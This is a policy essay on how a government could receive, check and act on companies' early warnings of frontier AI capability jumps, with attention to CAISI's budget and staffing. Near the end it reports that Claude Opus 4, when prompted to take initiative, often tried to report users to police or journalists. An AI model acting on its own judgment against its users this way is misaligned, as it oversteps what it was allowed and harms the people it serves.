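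Acting on a warning starts with a named recipient. Google DeepMind has promised to "share information with appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical level, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but the promise leaves the company to work out which authorities are appropriate. The government should name one office, with a phone line answered day and night and staff who can read a test log. Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people. The office also needs the direct line to senior officials that IFP proposes for CAISI, so that a warning doesn't depend on who has a call scheduled that day.

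The next step is a standard reporting form. Mehta's form covers where the company is using the model, what evidence it has of the capability, and how well it protects the model. It leaves out model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details. For early warning, the form should also cover how the model compares with the company's best public one, when staff first saw the result, and how the person reporting it learned of it. The last answer lets officials spot when two reports have the same origin.

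Vague wording would undermine the form. Many experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too loose. Some companies would report everything to avoid liability, while others would hold back because they weren't sure that legal protections applied. In a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology notes that officials still have no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. An agreed score on a named test is easier to apply, though the agency would have to replace the test when it became too easy for new models.

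Staff then check the report against an independent source. They can run a short test of their own, ask a supplier about computing orders, or look at other companies. Mehta suggests watching for several developers crossing the same threshold at about the same time, which no single company can see. This is weaker evidence if the companies all use the same benchmark, because a flaw in the benchmark would affect every score.

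The assessment needs a time limit. Allowing one day to decide whether a report is urgent and seven more to judge whether the jump is likely, unlikely or unclear would have left 19 of the 27 days before Astra's first release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company could release its model if testing wasn't finished in time, so, as Khan points out, the testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish. For early warning, regulators should instead treat an unresolved alarm as real when choosing responses that impose little burden.

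If several reports arrive at once, staff have to choose which to assess first. Mehta proposes a score for the damage a misbehaving model could do:

score = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many systems and users it reaches. A and R run from 0 to 1. Suppose an undisclosed model has C = 100, A = 0.9 and R = 0.02, and a weaker public one has C = 50, A = 0.5 and R = 0.8 (again invented). Multiplying the three values gives the undisclosed model a score of 1.8 and the public one a score of 20. That ranking is reasonable for judging the risk of accidents today but wrong for early warning, which is mostly about models that few people can use yet. Mehta would set a minimum value of R for very capable models. An early-warning desk could leave R out.

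Finally, the agency needs responses that it has fixed in advance.

| What the agency knows | Response | Time to start |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | Ask the company privately, and put the same question to its competitors | 1 day |
| One alarm that the answers don't explain | Test the model, and bring in experts from other agencies | 3 days |
| Two independent alarms, or a government test that confirms the first | Warn CISA, the NSA and the makers of affected software in confidence | 1 day |
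| A confirmed jump, with release or theft likely before defenders are ready | Take the case to the National Security Council, which can consider asking for a delay | Same day |

A response is worth making if its cost is less than the chance of a jump multiplied by the harm it would prevent. After one alarm, a $1 million test is worthwhile if it would save more than about $3.25 million when the jump is real. Warning hundreds of software makers has a drawback beyond the expense of sending the warnings, because the makers will stop listening after a few false alarms. In the invented example, a single channel raises an alarm about once a year, and most of its alarms are false, while two independent channels agree about once every two and a half years.

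Egan and colleagues recommend writing "policy playbooks" that list the government's legal powers for each kind of risk and the officials who must decide. Ordinary rulemaking takes two to three years, so officials will have to rely on powers they already have. The playbooks also need to be kept up to date; the national plan for responding to cyberattacks went eight years without a substantive revision.

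*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments should plan around what they would need to be able to do in a crisis, because they can't accurately compare the risks. It points out that developers' published thresholds differ and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. This is a good argument for building defences, such as faster patching, that would help in many different crises. But officials still need a threshold, even a poor one, to decide when to use those defences.

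*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical case in which all of this works. Partway through a training run, a developer discovers that its model has become much better at hacking. The developer tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and patch flaws in critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves almost nothing with it. A year's lead is probably optimistic, given how closely open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber capability and how long CISA waited for full access to Mythos.

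### Separating the recipient from the enforcer

Bank examiners receive confidential information and can also punish a bank based on it. Combining the roles saves time, and a company will take a question more seriously from someone who can fine it. Splitting them can also leave each agency with only part of the information. Egan and colleagues cite the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which concluded that the government had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them but had scattered it across agencies.

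Companies choose how much to volunteer. Egan and colleagues cite a report that a frontier developer's lawyers advised it not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Pilots had a similar fear, which is why NASA collects their reports instead of the FAA.

A reporting scheme can easily combine the roles by accident. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and CAISI assess them. The bureau runs export controls, which took Fable 5 offline in June, so a developer would be warning the office best placed to stop it from selling the model. Having CAISI receive the reports instead would reassure few companies, because IFP wants CAISI to inform export control policy on AI products, and CAISI and the bureau both answer to the Secretary of Commerce.

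Early warning probably works better if one agency receives companies' reports and another enforces the rules, provided that Congress separates them by law. The receiving agency could tell defenders whatever they need to protect their systems. It could not give the report to an agency that wanted to fine the company, unless the company had deliberately lied or lives were in immediate danger. An enforcer could still investigate, but it would have to find the facts itself. Such a law would probably not stop a president from restricting a model that threatens national security. Congress could still require officials to tell the company what the threat is and hear its answer before acting, except in an emergency.

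### What to publish and whom to tell

Publishing warnings after a delay would keep attackers from learning immediately what a new model does best, but would still let outsiders judge the agency. Six months after a model's release, the agency could publish what it had heard, when it heard it and how it responded. For models that companies never release, it could publish yearly totals. Congress shouldn't have to wait that long. Egan and colleagues propose sending it quarterly reports, with classified sections where necessary.

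Allied governments have a strong claim to be told sooner, since their hospitals and banks run much of the same software. But each additional recipient could leak the information. The agency could reduce that risk by telling allies at once which systems need fixing and waiting until release to say which model found the flaws. Even a notice that brief about its Medicare portal would have helped Australia. Mehta proposes a common reporting form and agreements to recognise one another's work, modelled on international bank rules that each country's own supervisors apply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that sharing information about AI risks across borders and practising for them together are currently among the most evident gaps.

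An ally can also supply the independent second source. If UK AISI tests a model with tools it built, its result is much stronger evidence than a second reading of the company's figures.

**Smaller developers.** Requiring every developer to report would protect the largest ones from competition, because they can most easily afford the lawyers. Mehta would scale the duties to a developer's capability and reach. Khan warns that audits and tests can still be a barrier to a start-up just as it reaches the frontier. But if all small companies were exempt, regulators would miss a jump at a company with few staff and a clever method. A better rule would apply to any developer whose model passes an agreed score, and would require a one-page form and a test that the government pays for.

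**Open-weight developers.** Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a warning is of little use after release. This is a reason to ask even small open-weight developers for advance notice. But their models usually trail the frontier, so few of their releases will be jumps, and many of the strongest come from Chinese companies that may ignore an American request. The agency can still test those models without permission on the day they are released. The White House framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which would be a mistake if one ever became the most capable model.

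### CAISI's capacity

CAISI is the obvious American recipient, but it is very small for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for AI research at its parent institute, NIST. IFP's figure is about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

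Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, told NIST's advisers that the administration had asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos came out. It estimates that a minimal centre would need $26 million, and that one able to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI plan would need $84 million. Egan and colleagues recommended $59.2 million in 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

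IFP's figures can be used to estimate how many staff these budgets would fund. IFP proposes 184 staff at about $350,000 each, including benefits and support, which comes to $64.4 million. It adds 10 percent for overhead, then 10 percent of the new total for contractors and 8 percent of that same total for computing power. The result is just under $84 million, or about $454,000 per employee.

| Yearly budget | Status | Staff at IFP's cost per head |
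|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's limit for 2026 | 22 |
| $28 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 62 |
| $59.2 million | Proposal by Egan and colleagues | 130 |
| $84 million | Proposal by IFP | 184 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

With 22 people, CAISI could staff a telephone line around the clock and have 17 left for everything else. It could not place six-person teams at six companies, which would take 36 people. With 62 people, it could do both and have about 20 left for testing. Even the $84 million budget includes only $5.7 million for computing power, enough for about four automated searches as large as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 at the price assumed earlier.

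Hiring may be harder than getting the money. Egan and colleagues found that the top salary in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluation was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. IFP suggests using special pay authorities for senior researchers. CAISI also lacks a permanent director. In July, Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI temporarily, and ABC News found the post still unfilled in November.

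Both parties in Congress have shown some interest in fixing this. In June, the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, Tech Jack Solutions reports, but Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

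### How the system fails

To judge how well the system works, an overseer such as an inspector general or a congressional committee needs a log of every warning, with the time of each step, and the right to compare that log with what models turned out to do after release. Counting disasters won't work, because there may be none for years even if the system works badly.

| Failure | What she would see |
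|---|---|
| Capture by the companies | Final assessments milder than the drafts, agreed scores that rise whenever a model gets near them, and staff leaving for companies they assessed |
| Leaks | Confidential details in the press or in competitors' plans, and officials opening files on models they don't work on |
| Warnings nobody acts on | Alarms still open after the deadline, the same finding sent again and again, and defenders who never got a call |
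| Companies that stop talking | Officials learning of jumps from the news, vaguer forecasts, and lawyers at meetings where engineers used to be |

Mehta recommends guarding against regulatory capture with a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise to check companies' claims. Mehta also worries that a government will use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. An overseer could recognize this misuse if officials asked for data that no assessment needs, or treated one company strictly for results they excused in another. Limits on how the government may use the reports would help, as would a law that expires unless Congress renews it.

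CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House could lead to either outcome, though ABC News reports that some people think it could also bring the centre more money. The log would show whether findings changed after the White House saw them.

Leaks are easier to trace if each recipient gets a slightly different copy of a sensitive report. Unanswered warnings are harder to prevent, as the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank showed. Exercises can reveal this problem before a real warning does. Mehta proposes simulating events such as a theft by an insider or capability jumps at several companies at once, then measuring how long officials take to sort the reports and how many of the planned protections are put in place. Some exercises should be unannounced, because a team that has prepared for a drill will respond faster than one that gets an unexpected call on a Sunday.

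Companies have a reason to withhold findings even if the agency treats them well. Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Egan and colleagues note that other companies' models sometimes did the same in later tests. Anthropic's model seemed riskier because the company had looked for the problem and published what it found.

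Silence is hard to interpret, because there may be nothing to report. In the invented example, the chance of two years without a jump is 0.9^8, or 43 percent, so that would not be unusual. But a working channel also gives false alarms, so the chance that it would give no alarm of any kind for two years is 0.74^8, or about 9 percent. If a channel has been completely silent for that long, an overseer should suspect that people have stopped using it.
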